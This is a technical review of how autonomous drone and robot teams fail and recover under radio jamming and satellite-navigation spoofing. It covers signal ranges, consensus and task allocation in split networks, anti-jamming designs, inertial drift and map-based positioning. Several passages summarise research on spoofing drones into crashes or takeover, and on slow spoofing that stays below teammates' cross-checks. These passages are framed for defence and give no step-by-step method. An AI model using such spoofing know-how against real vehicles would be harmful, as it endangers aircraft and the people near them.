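# Operational Robustness of Multi-Agent Autonomous Systems in Contested Electromagnetic Environments

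## What jamming and spoofing take away from a team of autonomous machines

A multi-agent autonomous system is a group of machines, such as drones, boats or ground robots, that share a task and work out most of the details among themselves. Each machine, or agent, senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person steering it. Agents that coordinate on one job form a team. For example, twelve drones are a team if they divide a valley among themselves and search it, but not if each has its own pilot. "Swarm" usually means a large team, but the US Government Accountability Office's definition, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, covers anything from three drones to thousands. A supervisor is the person who directs and monitors the team without steering each machine.

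Most of these teams depend on radio to work together. A link is a working radio connection between two agents, or between an agent and a person. Most outdoor machines also use radio signals from GPS or another global navigation satellite system (GNSS) to find their position. A contested electromagnetic environment is a place where someone deliberately interferes with radio, navigation or sensor signals. Civil aircraft now routinely fly through such places. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025, with hotspots around conflict zones, the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean (*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment*, 2026). Unlike an airliner, a small drone has no crew to fall back on and often has few other means of navigation.

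### Jamming, spoofing and ordinary trouble

Jamming drowns out the wanted signal with a stronger one, so the receiver gets nothing usable. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction for satellite navigation in a guide for pilots, reprinted in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). The FAA adds that the effects of spoofing can begin at once or after a delay, and can outlast the false signal.

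Spoofing is usually more dangerous than jamming. IATA says that crews notice jamming immediately because systems stop receiving, whereas a false position can appear in the cockpit without warning. Uncrewed agents have the same problem. Designers can write a rule for what an agent does when its position is missing, but a false position that passes the software's checks will not trigger any rule.

Usage varies outside aviation. *Airport GPS Disruption Best Practices*, from the airport trade body ACI, notes that no common vocabulary exists and that one group may classify a GPS disruption as radio interference and another as a cyberattack. The terms "jamming" and "spoofing" also apply beyond satellite navigation, since an opponent can drown out or fake a command link or a radar echo.

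Many disruptions occur without an opponent. Solar storms disrupt satellite signals, buildings reflect them, and a faulty television transmitter can act as a jammer. A team can also overload its own radio channel. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of drones lighter than 50 grams, describes large, centrally controlled swarms that fill the available bandwidth with their own traffic.

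Congestion and jamming can look much the same at the receiver because messages stop arriving in both cases. Noise occurs regardless of what the team is doing, so a designer can estimate how often it will occur and leave a margin, but an opponent can choose the moment, the place and the link whose loss would do the most harm. *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of multi-robot systems (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), describes the best-designed complex networks as robust to random component failures but remarkably fragile to targeted attacks. A team's success on a noisy channel is therefore weak evidence of how it will cope with a jammer.

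### Why the nearer transmitter wins

Radio energy spreads out as it travels. In open space the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter twice as far away delivers a quarter of the power. What decides whether a message gets through is the ratio of unwanted to wanted power at the receiver. With similar antennas and nothing in the way, that ratio is

$$\frac{U}{W} = \frac{P_u}{P_w}\left(\frac{d_w}{d_u}\right)^2$$

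where $P_u$ and $P_w$ are the powers of the unwanted and wanted transmitters and $d_u$ and $d_w$ their distances from the receiver. Take two agents 1 km apart and an unwanted transmitter of equal power 500 m from the one that is listening. The unwanted signal arrives four times as strong. If the agents close to 250 m and the other distance stays the same, the wanted signal is four times as strong instead. (Usable range also depends on antennas, terrain and the way the signal carries its data.) Since the contest takes place at the receiver, a link can fail in one direction only: an agent close to the jammer may hear nothing while its teammates still hear it.

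Satellite navigation signals are at a serious disadvantage against jamming and spoofing because they are very weak when they arrive. *GNSS compared to terrestrial signals*, from the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), gives the figures. A navigation satellite transmits about 30 watts from some 23,000 km away, and the signal weakens on the way by a factor of about $10^{18}$. It arrives below the natural background noise, and receivers can use it only because they hold a copy of its code and add up many stretches of signal that match. The signal from a phone mast 10 km away weakens by a factor of about $10^{11}$, so at equal transmission power it would arrive ten million times stronger. International rules keep the two kinds of signal apart by giving them different frequencies. Unlike the satellites, phones and masts can also raise their power in steps when reception is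 poor.

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the slightly different arrival times of signals from several satellites, as NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?* explains. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns, three of position and one of time. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so very small errors in apparent arrival time cause large position errors. A false signal can shift the receiver's clock as well as its calculated position.

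### What a team draws from the spectrum

Commands reach a drone directly from a controller within line of sight or, for more sophisticated aircraft, by satellite. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, notes that the long distances make the satellite link weaker and easier to jam or spoof. Drones also exchange data with each other. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), each drone in a typical distributed team repeatedly reads its sensors, sends its position and velocity to the others, uses the data they send back to work out its distance and relative speed, and steers accordingly. The least visible dependence is on a common clock, which agents need to put reports in order and, in many radio designs, to take turns on the channel.

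Radar is a special case because its signal travels out and back. The energy spreads on both legs, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, and an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the power. Cameras and motion sensors transmit nothing and keep working under radio jamming.

| What the team draws | What it loses when this goes | What a false version can cause |
|---|---|---|
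| Commands from the supervisor | New orders, corrections, the power to call off a task | Agents carry out an order that the supervisor never gave |
| Messages between agents | Knowledge of where teammates are and who is doing what | Agents steer around, or towards, teammates who are elsewhere |
| Position | The ability to hold a route, a boundary or a search pattern | The team goes to the wrong place with no alarm |
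| Time | The order of reports and turns on the radio channel | Old reports pass for new ones |
| Radar and other active sensing | Obstacles and other craft in darkness, fog or dust | Agents dodge objects that do not exist or miss real ones |

These losses usually occur together. According to IATA, interference with satellite navigation can degrade an airliner's terrain warning, its broadcasts of its own position, its collision-avoidance system and its text link to air traffic control, which gets its time from GPS. A drone team that shares satellite positions has a similar vulnerability, since a bad position corrupts the agent's own navigation and every message that contains it. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after the interference ended.

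### Three ways to coordinate

Under central control, one ground station or one craft collects reports from every agent, computes a plan and sends each agent its part. A planner that has all the information can find the best plan for the whole team. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) cites as drawbacks the communication bottleneck and the single point of failure, meaning one component whose loss stops everything. Some laboratory swarms of tiny drones take central control to its extreme. An outside computer does the planning, cameras on the walls measure where each drone is, and the drones do little more than stay level. If the computer or its radio channel is lost, the swarm has no plan. Every agent also has to stay within range of the station.

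A leader with followers needs less traffic. The leader chooses the path and the others keep station on it, which is simple and scales well, but *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) notes that the structure fails if the leader does. This moves the single point of failure from the ground station into the field, often closer to the interference. Designers can reduce this risk by tying the followers to several leaders, or by splitting the swarm into clusters, each with its own leader, so that losing one leader strands only one cluster. The Hoover Institution suggests a cheap variant in which one expensive drone commands many simple ones over beams of light, which are much harder to jam than radio. The simple drones would need only receivers, but then they could not report back, and they would still depend on the commanding drone.

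In a fully distributed team, each agent computes its own movements from what its neighbours report, and no single machine is indispensable for coordination. Most research on contested environments starts from this advantage, but such a team can still have single points of failure. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) notes that a network of drones that communicate directly with one another still needs at least one member with a link to the ground or to a satellite. If exactly one drone has that link, the supervisor's contact with the whole team depends on it. And if all the agents get their position from the same satellites, one jammer can degrade them all at once, even if decision-making is spread evenly across the team.

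### Failures that only a team can have

A team of drones relies on messages between its members, which a lone drone on a stored route does not need, and each link can be jammed. A speaker in a talk published by the 106th Rescue Wing of the US Air National Guard said that once communication between the drones breaks down, "the notion of a swarm stops being meaningful". The speaker also called the practical effect of jamming an open question, because it depends so much on whether the team has a leader and how many paths a message can take.

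Agents often relay messages for one another, so jamming one in the middle may split the team into two groups that cannot communicate with each other. One broken link can thus lead to a loss of communication across the network. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) gives this danger as the reason jamming hurts swarms more than single drones. Agents that lose track of one another can also collide.

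Some benefits of teamwork appear suddenly as a team grows and can vanish just as suddenly when it shrinks. Prorok and colleagues give the example of a search in which some robots must form a chain to relay findings to a distant base. Extra robots may add little until there are enough to complete the chain, and then performance jumps. A team with just enough robots for the chain loses that whole gain when one drops out.

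A single event can also disable several agents at once, which is called common-cause failure. Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* that identical agents are brittle because whatever defeats one is likely to defeat the rest in the same way. They recommend mixing types, for instance by using a high-flying aircraft to relay messages for small drones below. But specialised hardware can also prevent an agent from changing roles, and a team with only one relay aircraft has a new single point of failure. Diversity helps most when at least two members can do each essential job.

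However, the usual argument for teams, which GAO makes, is that they can carry on when individual drones fail. Whether they can depends on what counts as success. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) models vehicles that must survey an entire area and carry the data home, with no radio contact on the way. When the vehicles divided the area between them, every one had to return, and the chance of success fell from 0.71 with one vehicle to 0.64 with seven. When each vehicle covered the whole area by its own route, only one had to return, and the chance rose from 0.71 to 0.9998.

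The second result assumes that the vehicles fail independently, which the researchers justify by sending them on different routes at different times. Jamming over a wide area would violate that assumption. If one event had a one-in-ten chance of disabling all seven vehicles at once, the 0.9998 would drop to about 0.90, and adding more vehicles would not raise it above that.

### Robustness, resilience and what to measure

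Robustness is how well a system keeps performing during a disruption, and resilience is how well it recovers or adapts afterwards. According to Prorok and colleagues, a robust team withstands a disturbance, usually one its designers foresaw, without changing its structure, while a resilient team reorganises to cope with one they did not foresee.

Gaiewski and colleagues compared a robust plan with a resilient one. The robust plan sends every vehicle everywhere. The resilient plan divides the area and then sends survivors back to cover whatever the lost vehicles missed. Across ten altered versions of the map, both plans succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, but the robust plan lost about 1.8 to 2.7 vehicles per mission and the resilient plan 0.7 to 0.8. The resilient plan needs time to recharge and reprogram the survivors, which the model treats as negligible. It also depends on the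 opponent not learning the routes.

Joshi and colleagues offer a single score for comparing teams:

$$R = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\frac{J_f}{J_{\text{nom}}}$$

Here $F$ is a list of possible failures, $J_f$ is performance under failure $f$, and $J_{\text{nom}}$ is performance when nothing goes wrong. They call it a resilience index, though it measures robustness unless the test runs long enough for the team to recover. Averaging can also hide a complete collapse. A team that loses no performance under nine kinds of failure and collapses under a tenth scores 0.9, even though a competent opponent would choose to cause the tenth.

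Separate measures are therefore more informative than one score. Five matter most for teams under interference:

- Mission success is the share of runs in which the team completes its task, and it means little without the definition of "complete".
- Collisions, with teammates or with anything else, need their own count, because a team can finish its task and still lose machines on the way.
- Position error is the distance between where an agent is and where its navigation places it. If spoofing shifts every agent by the same amount, the spacing within the team stays correct while the whole team is in the wrong place, so a test has to check both.
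- Time out of contact runs from the loss of a link until messages flow again, which may be well after the interference stops.
- Supervisor load covers how much a person has to watch, decide and repair at once. The FAA's list of what interference can do to pilots includes heavier workload, fatigue, poorer awareness of the situation and mistrust of the aircraft's own systems, and a supervisor may face all of these with a dozen machines to look after.

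## How coordination fails when messages are lost or late

As a jammer approaches, a team's network breaks up in stages. The interference first lowers the ratio of signal to interference and noise at each receiver, and some messages stop arriving. Communication range shrinks, so the longest links fail first, and links keep failing until the network splits into groups that cannot reach each other. Coordination can fail well before the last link does, because the procedures agents use to agree on a plan work only if message loss and delay stay within limits.

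### From a weaker signal to a split network

A radio can decode a message only if the wanted signal exceeds the jamming by some factor, which depends on how the radio encodes its data. Call this factor the required signal-to-jamming ratio, $\rho$. In open space, with equal antennas, the greatest distance at which two agents can communicate is

$$d_{\max} = d_u\sqrt{\frac{P_w}{\rho\,P_u}}$$

where $d_u$ is the distance from the receiving agent to the jammer, $P_w$ is the power of the agents' radios and $P_u$ is the power of the jammer. With a 1 W radio, a 10 W jammer and a required ratio of 10, the square root comes to one tenth. The usable range is therefore 500 m when the jammer is 5 km away and 200 m when it is 2 km away.

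Now place four drones in a line, 400 m apart and all roughly the same distance from the jammer. At 5 km each drone can reach its immediate neighbours, and messages can travel the length of the line. At 2 km every drone is isolated. The change comes abruptly, at 4 km, where all three remaining links reach their limit together. (The formula leaves out background noise, which limits range even when nobody is jamming.)

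Terrain can greatly increase or reduce these ranges. Near the ground or among buildings, power falls faster than the square of distance. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) uses the third power in one of its simulated radio channels. If both signals weaken at that rate, the jammer's signal loses more because it travels further. The usable range with the jammer at 2 km then rises from 200 m to about 430 m, and the line would hold. But if the jammer has a clear view from a hill while the drones fly low among trees, only the drones' signals suffer the steeper loss. If that loss applies from the first metre, the range with the jammer at 5 km drops from 500 m to about 63 m. Antennas matter as much. One that receives the jammer 100 times more weakly than it receives a teammate multiplies the range by ten, but it adds weight, needs aiming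 and doesn't help when the jammer and the teammate lie in the same direction.

Links also fail intermittently rather than at a sharp boundary, because reflections strengthen and weaken a signal from moment to moment. Lott and Honary model this variation as Rayleigh fading, a standard random pattern. If the four drones' signals fade this way under steady jamming from 5 km, only about 53 per cent of messages between neighbours get through, even though the average ratio is 15.6, above the required 10. A message from one end of the line to the other needs three hops and arrives about 15 per cent of the time unless the drones resend it. With the jammer at 2 km, about 2 per cent of messages get through even a single hop.

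Resending a message works well when losses are random but poorly when interference comes in bursts. If a quarter of all messages fail independently, the chance of losing four copies in a row is 0.4 per cent. In one of Lott and Honary's channels, the average loss is the same but comes in bursts averaging nearly seven messages, which raises that chance to about 15 per cent. A jammer that switches on and off also causes losses in bursts, so the average loss rate is a poor predictor of how long an agent will go without news.

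### Reaching agreement through neighbours

Agents in a distributed team often need a common value, such as a search altitude, a heading or a time to turn back. Consensus is a procedure by which they reach one by exchanging messages only with their neighbours, meaning the agents with which they have a working link. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, worked out how fast the standard procedure converges and how much delay it can stand. Each agent $i$ holds a value $x_i$ and keeps moving it towards the values of its neighbours, $N_i$:

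$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_{j\in N_i}(x_j - x_i)$$

Suppose the four drones start with preferred altitudes of 100, 110, 150 and 160 m. The second drone's neighbours are 10 m below and 40 m above its value, so it moves up. If links work in both directions and the network is connected, all four drones end at the average of the starting values, 130 m, even though the two at the ends never exchange a message.

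How quickly this happens depends on the shape of the network, which engineers record in a matrix called the Laplacian. It has one row and one column per agent, with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two agents share a link. For four agents in a line it is

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The zero corresponds to full agreement, which does not change, and the others are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement die away. The slowest pattern to die away has high values at one end of the line and low values at the other. Its rate, $\lambda_2 = 0.586$, sets the speed of the whole procedure. This disagreement shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_2 t}$ and halves about every 1.18 time units. The length of a time unit depends on how strongly the designer makes agents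 react to their neighbours.

The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_n$, sets the limit on delay. It belongs to the pattern in which neighbours are alternately high and low, the one that agents correct most forcefully. When messages arrive late, agents keep correcting a difference that has already closed, and they overshoot. Olfati-Saber and Murray proved that the team still reaches the average if the delay $\tau$ is the same on every link and

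$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_n}$$

and that it fails to do so otherwise. For the line the limit is about 0.46 time units. Past it, each swing is larger than the one before. Designers can double the tolerable delay by making agents react half as strongly, but agreement then takes twice as long.

With these two eigenvalues, the four drones' fortunes can be followed as the jammer closes in:

| Jammer's distance | Usable range | Links left, of six | $\lambda_2$ | Time to halve the slowest disagreement | Delay limit |
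|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km | 1,500 m | 6 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 km | 1,000 m | 5 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 5 km | 500 m | 3 | 0.586 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 2 km | 200 m | 0 | 0 | never | none applies |

Losing half the links slows agreement nearly sevenfold, even while the network remains connected. Long links contribute disproportionately to the speed of agreement. In *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) simulated 100 agents with 300 links. Agreement was about 22 times faster when some links were randomly rewired to join distant parts of the network than when each agent was linked only to its nearest neighbours. To get a comparable speed from nearest-neighbour links alone, they needed 1,000 links. Jamming breaks the long links first because signals between distant agents are the weakest.

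Extra links can make coordination unstable when messages are slow. In a team of twelve where eleven drones communicate only through one hub, the largest eigenvalue is 12 and the delay limit is 0.13 time units. The same twelve in a ring can tolerate 0.39, though they agree about four times more slowly. Olfati-Saber and colleagues advise against networks with such hubs for this reason. They also analyse a formation of vehicles whose controls respond with a lag, and it becomes unstable when one vehicle also uses its position relative to one additional teammate.

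If the middle link of the line fails, the second-smallest eigenvalue falls to zero. The first two drones settle at 105 m and the other two at 155 m, and waiting longer does not bring the pairs together. Each pair settles more than three times faster than the whole line did, because only two agents have to agree instead of four. An agent that judged the team's health by how quickly its neighbours' values converged would therefore register an improvement when the team split. The only direct evidence of the split is that messages from some teammates stop arriving, and a drone can notice this only if it keeps a list of the teammates it expects to hear from.

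Agents resume progress towards a common value when a lost link returns. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report a 2003 theorem by Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse under which agents reach agreement even if the network never connects all of them at any one moment, provided that the links which appear during each successive interval would together connect everyone. This is encouraging for teams under intermittent jamming, but the theorem guarantees agreement only in the long run, not by a deadline. Under the averaging rule it uses, the final value also depends on the order in which links came and went, so nobody can calculate it beforehand, and a team could agree on an altitude that its supervisor did not expect.

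Later theory has also loosened the limit on delay. The limit of 0.46 applies when each agent compares a neighbour's old value with its own value from the same past moment. If each agent instead compares the old value with its own current one, no agent moves outside the range of values that the team has recently held, so the swings cannot grow, although the team may no longer settle on the true average. Proskurnikov and Calafiore (2020), in *New Results on Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms*, proved that averaging procedures can reach agreement under unknown but bounded delays, without the steady connectivity that earlier proofs required. Their conditions include a rough balance of influence between agents over time, which jamming can upset by cutting links in one direction only. All these results also depend on the messages carrying genuine values, and false values cause a different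 kind of failure.

### Sharing out tasks in a split team

Teams need to settle who does what as well as what altitude to fly at. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced a method that researchers still use as a standard of comparison, the consensus-based bundle algorithm. It works like an auction with no auctioneer:

1. Each agent builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle. It repeatedly adds whichever task is worth most given the route it already has, and it bids that worth.
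2. Agents tell their neighbours the highest bid they know of for each task and which agent made it, so the best bids spread through the network.
3. An agent that receives a higher bid for one of its tasks gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it had valued those on the assumption that it would be passing that way.
4. The agents repeat these steps until no list changes.

On a connected network, the auction ends with each task on at most one drone's list. If the team splits into two pairs while eight tasks remain, each pair holds its own auction. Neither pair receives the other's bids, so each may assign all eight tasks to its own members. Both auctions would then end normally, but with every task assigned twice.

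Tasks can also go undone because agents rely on outdated records. If a drone's record from before the split shows that a teammate on the other side won task six, the drone leaves that task alone, even if the teammate has since crashed or given it up. Time spent on duplicated tasks also makes agents late for tasks with deadlines. When the two halves reconnect, the auction compares bids without regard to how far each agent has already travelled, so an agent may have to abandon a task it has nearly reached and find that the alternatives have expired.

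Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated drones that deliver medicine or food to people trapped after a disaster. Each delivery has a fixed deadline, and the drones' radios reach only 250 m. The team spends much of its time in what the researchers call information islands. Standard methods, which settle the whole allocation before anyone moves, did badly because most of the team could not take part in the negotiation. The researchers' own method lets drones renegotiate as they fly. It penalises tasks far from a drone's home area, prevents drones from taking over a task that a teammate is already serving or about to reach, and moves tasks near their deadlines into an emergency pool.

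That method completed about 80 per cent of tasks, roughly 20 percentage points more than the standard methods. When the same standard bidding rules could also renegotiate in flight, its lead fell to about seven points. Around two thirds of the gain therefore came from not waiting for everyone to agree, and the rest from the new rules. The method also required more messages and caused some wasted travel. A drone in this simulation turns away from a task that a teammate has finished or is already serving, so duplication causes wasted journeys but never double deliveries.

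A team can waste effort in the same way without splitting, if enough messages are lost. Lott and Honary compared six methods of sharing tasks in 112,500 simulated missions, in which four robots had to visit ten places on a grid. A robot crosses a place off its list when it gets there or receives a report that a teammate has. If that report is lost, the robot travels to a place a teammate has already visited. In a separate test, the robots stood still and negotiated a complete plan. As communication worsened, three of the five methods in that test, including an asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm, could no longer produce a plan that covered every place exactly once or could not keep one stable. The other two succeeded under every condition tested with ten places.

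Those two methods rely less on bids. In the first, each robot predicts what its teammates will do and then checks the prediction against their messages. In the second, each robot works out the best plan for the whole team and carries out its own part. If all robots start from the same facts, they get the same plan without negotiating. The stationary test favoured the second method, because every robot had the same facts and the method sent no messages that could be lost. But it also did well in the moving missions, where robots could lose track of one another. Averaged over the 24 impaired conditions, its longest single route was within about 1 per cent of the best method's, and it sent the fewest messages per step of travel.

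Before each move in the benchmark, a robot announces the square it is about to enter. The simulation delivers all of these announcements, but a jammer could block them. The results therefore measure wasted travel under message loss and give no information about collisions.

Settings that suit a good network can also be wrong for a bad one. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), Lott and Honary varied how many future tasks each robot could commit to and dropped a quarter of all messages at random. For the version of the bundle algorithm in their study, lost messages added 19.7 per cent to the team's total travel when robots committed to one task at a time and 64.7 per cent when they could commit to twelve. A longer list contains more commitments that can go out of date. The longest lists gave the least total travel with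 perfect communication, but with the losses the best length was two, and teams that kept the longest lists travelled 14.4 per cent further than they would have at that length. The method based on predicting teammates still did best with long lists. These figures come from independent losses on a grid without obstacles, and the researchers caution that losses that come in bursts could change them.

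### Defences and what they cost

Moving closer together is the simplest defence. According to the range formula, with the jammer 2 km away, the four drones regain contact if they reduce their spacing from 400 m to 200 m. Raising the power of every radio from 1 W to 4 W would have the same effect. Both options have drawbacks. The closer spacing halves the width of ground that the line covers and leaves less room to avoid collisions. Higher power drains batteries faster, makes the drones easier to detect and increases the interference they cause one another.

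A team can also route messages around the jammed area or place a relay in a gap. A relay midway between two drones halves the distance of each hop, which quadruples the power of the wanted signal at each receiver. But every hop adds delay and another transmission on the channel, and the relay cannot easily do other work. Liu and Zhang object that keeping a short-range team permanently connected restricts the area it can cover and reduces capable rescue drones to radio relays. Their drones can operate out of contact and exchange information when they happen to meet.

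A team that sends fewer messages has fewer to lose. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) notes that exchanging bids may become a bottleneck for the bundle algorithm in large teams or on narrow channels, and proposes a version in which agents decide when a message is worth sending. In *CoCoPlan* (2026), a team of real service robots in an office completed 11 tasks in 537 seconds with only five communication events. Under jamming, however, a robot cannot tell whether a silent teammate has nothing new to report or its messages are not getting through. Missing one exchange also matters more when only five are planned. Dividing the work in advance avoids some of these problems. In one arrangement simulated in *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), only one robot is eligible for each task, so no two robots with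 the same capability compete for it, but no teammate can step in if that robot fails.

When a team changes frequency, the jammer must either follow it or cover many channels. A 10 W jammer that spreads its power evenly over 100 channels puts only 0.1 W into each, which increases the usable range tenfold in the example above. But the agents must change together. To do this, they need either a message announcing the new channel, which may not arrive, or a sequence agreed in advance and synchronized clocks. Many teams set those clocks by satellite signals, which the same opponent may be jamming.

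In much recent research, software on the drone makes such choices. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and describes an anti-jamming agent as a loop that senses the spectrum, decides on a response and carries it out by changing channel, power, antenna direction or flight path. Most of the systems it discusses learn their responses by trial and error, and many model jamming as a game in which the jammer reacts to each move. Several drones can pool their measurements to locate a jammer better than one could alone.

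The obstacles Yang and colleagues list are serious for small machines. Training often takes far longer than an encounter allows, a drone can carry only limited computing and radio equipment, and a response learned against one jammer may not work against an unfamiliar one. A drone that mistakes its own team's congestion for jamming may also choose the wrong response. Raising power may overcome a jammer, but it doesn't help if every drone in a congested team does it. The survey reviews other people's designs and reports no experiment of its own.

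Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, describe most earlier work as confined to simulation and judged by the quality of the link, with no measure of what the vehicle then does. They built their defence and tried it on a real machine, a small wheeled robot driving laps of a square with sides of 1 m. A fixed transmitter 2 to 4 m away interfered with the robot's Wi-Fi for five seconds during the first lap. The researchers compared three ways of switching to another Wi-Fi band:

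| Design | Average time to recover the link |
|---|---|
| Fixed alarm threshold, one Wi-Fi radio that must leave one band and join the other | 6.001 s |
| Learned detector, same single radio | 2.549 s |
| Learned detector, two radios connected to both bands at all times | 0.141 s |

The learned detector cut the average recovery time by about 3.5 seconds. Adding a second radio cut the remaining time by a factor of about 18, because the robot only had to redirect its traffic, without logging on to a new network. The slowest design took longer to recover, on average, than the interference lasted. The robot's error in following the path, measured against a run without jamming, fell from 2.84 cm with the learned detector and one radio to 0.60 cm with two, a reduction of 78.9 per cent.

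These times start when the robot declares that it is under attack, so they exclude the time it takes to detect the attack. The transmitter sent a single steady tone on one band, and Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer able to follow the robot from band to band could defeat the method. The experiment used one robot, so it did not test whether a team can switch without losing members. A standing second link adds weight and uses battery power on every agent, and it protects only against failures that the two links do not share, whereas here both ran to the same router.

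## Finding position and time without trustworthy satellite signals

An agent whose links all work can still fail because it is in the wrong place. When jamming leaves the receiver without a position, the autopilot is prompted to switch to another method. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting false positions with its usual small error estimate, and the autopilot keeps steering by them. If a hovering drone's receiver falsely reports a drift of 10 m to the north, the autopilot flies the drone 10 m south, and its telemetry then shows it at its intended position.

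### False positions that pass the checks

Most autopilots combine satellite positions with readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The software predicts each new position from the last one and the measured motion, and discards a satellite position that differs too much from the prediction. This catches a sudden jump, but a false drift of a few centimetres per second can go undetected because the inertial sensors' own errors cause disagreements of about the same size. The software then treats the drift as real motion.

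*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns et al., 2014) reports a field test in which spoofing gave rudimentary control of a small rotorcraft and caused navigation errors so large that it crashed. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012), an earlier account of the 2012 tests, shows how a partial safeguard can fail. The drone took its height from an altimeter instead of the satellite receiver, but its software still used the receiver's vertical speed to predict height. When the receiver falsely reported a climb, the drone descended sharply. The researchers could easily cause a crash but found it hard to steer the drone precisely. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (Sathaye, Strohmeier et al., 2022) tested popular commercial drones in a controlled chamber and found them still vulnerable, though a complete takeover again required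 careful adjustment in real time.

More recent work looks at teams of drones, which can check their satellite positions against the distances they measure between themselves. In the simplest attack, one transmitter spoofs every drone, and all the receivers compute nearly the same position, which contradicts those distances. More elaborate spoofing shifts every drone by nearly the same amount and leaves the distances intact. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) simulated a slow shift of this kind. A published cross-check between teammates flagged it only 1.7 per cent of the time, below the check's false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The autopilot's built-in alarm did not trigger at any speed tested, from 2 to 20 cm per second. A monitor designed to detect disagreements between inertial and satellite measurements caught the spoofing in all 20 runs at each speed, with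 one false alarm in ten normal runs, but detecting the spoofing does not tell the team its true position.

A team may be able to detect spoofing from the signals themselves, because spoofing transmitters are much closer than satellites. A radio wave spreads out as a sphere, so it reaches the edge of a team slightly later than a flat wave would. For a drone at distance $q$ from the team's centre, across the line of sight, and a transmitter at distance $d$, the extra path is about $q^2/2d$. With $q$ = 45 m, this is 20 cm for a transmitter 5 km away and 0.05 mm for a satellite. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, simulated 16 drones that pooled their raw measurements to look for this difference. In straight flight, the drones detected the spoofing in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second windows. During a formation turn,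 they detected it in every window if their receivers measured speed precisely. Halving a team's width reduces the extra path to a quarter, so compact teams benefit much less from the method.

Digital signatures on satellite signals make forgery harder. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) mentions spoofing of US border-protection drones near Mexico and describes authenticated signals as largely unavailable to civilian operators. However, Europe's Galileo system has offered free signed navigation messages since July 2025, which a drone can use if its receiver checks the signatures. Signatures do not protect against jamming.

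### How fast inertial sensors drift

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so radio interference does not affect them. The software adds up acceleration to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance, which means that it adds up any constant error twice. An uncorrected accelerometer error $b$ produces, after time $t$, a position error of

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

An error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 18 m after one minute and 450 m after five. A steady error in the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, gradually tilts the software's estimate of which way is down, so the software counts a growing share of gravity as sideways acceleration. The resulting position error grows faster, with the cube of time, and is 125 times as large after five minutes as after one.

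Each drone in a team drifts in its own direction. If two drones hover 30 m apart on inertial sensors alone, and sensor errors make each accelerate towards the other at 0.01 m/s², they will collide after about 55 seconds.

Better sensors would lengthen these times. *Navigating Without GPS*, a proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center on how the US military should buy navigation systems, predicts that cold-atom sensors will drift far less, but puts their regular use on small platforms five to ten years away. For now, inertial sensors on small drones can only bridge short gaps between position fixes from another source.

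### Matching the ground to a map

Adding a camera slows the drift. In visual-inertial odometry, software tracks how the scene shifts between frames, so the error grows mainly with the distance flown. The drone can remove that error only by recognising something whose location is already mapped.

Matching camera images to a stored map requires light, a clear view and distinctive ground, and it can fail because of cloud, unusual lighting or a change of season. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing the arrangement of buildings, which changes little with the seasons. The software finds buildings in the camera images, joins successive frames into a local map, and links neighbouring buildings into triangles. It compares the triangles and building shapes with a public database,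 and each match counts as a vote for one location. The method cannot work where there are no buildings. On data from seven flights, it located the drone in all seven when searching within 9 km of a starting guess, and in five when searching within 12 km. The longer a drone goes without a fix, the larger the area it must search and the less likely it is to find its position.

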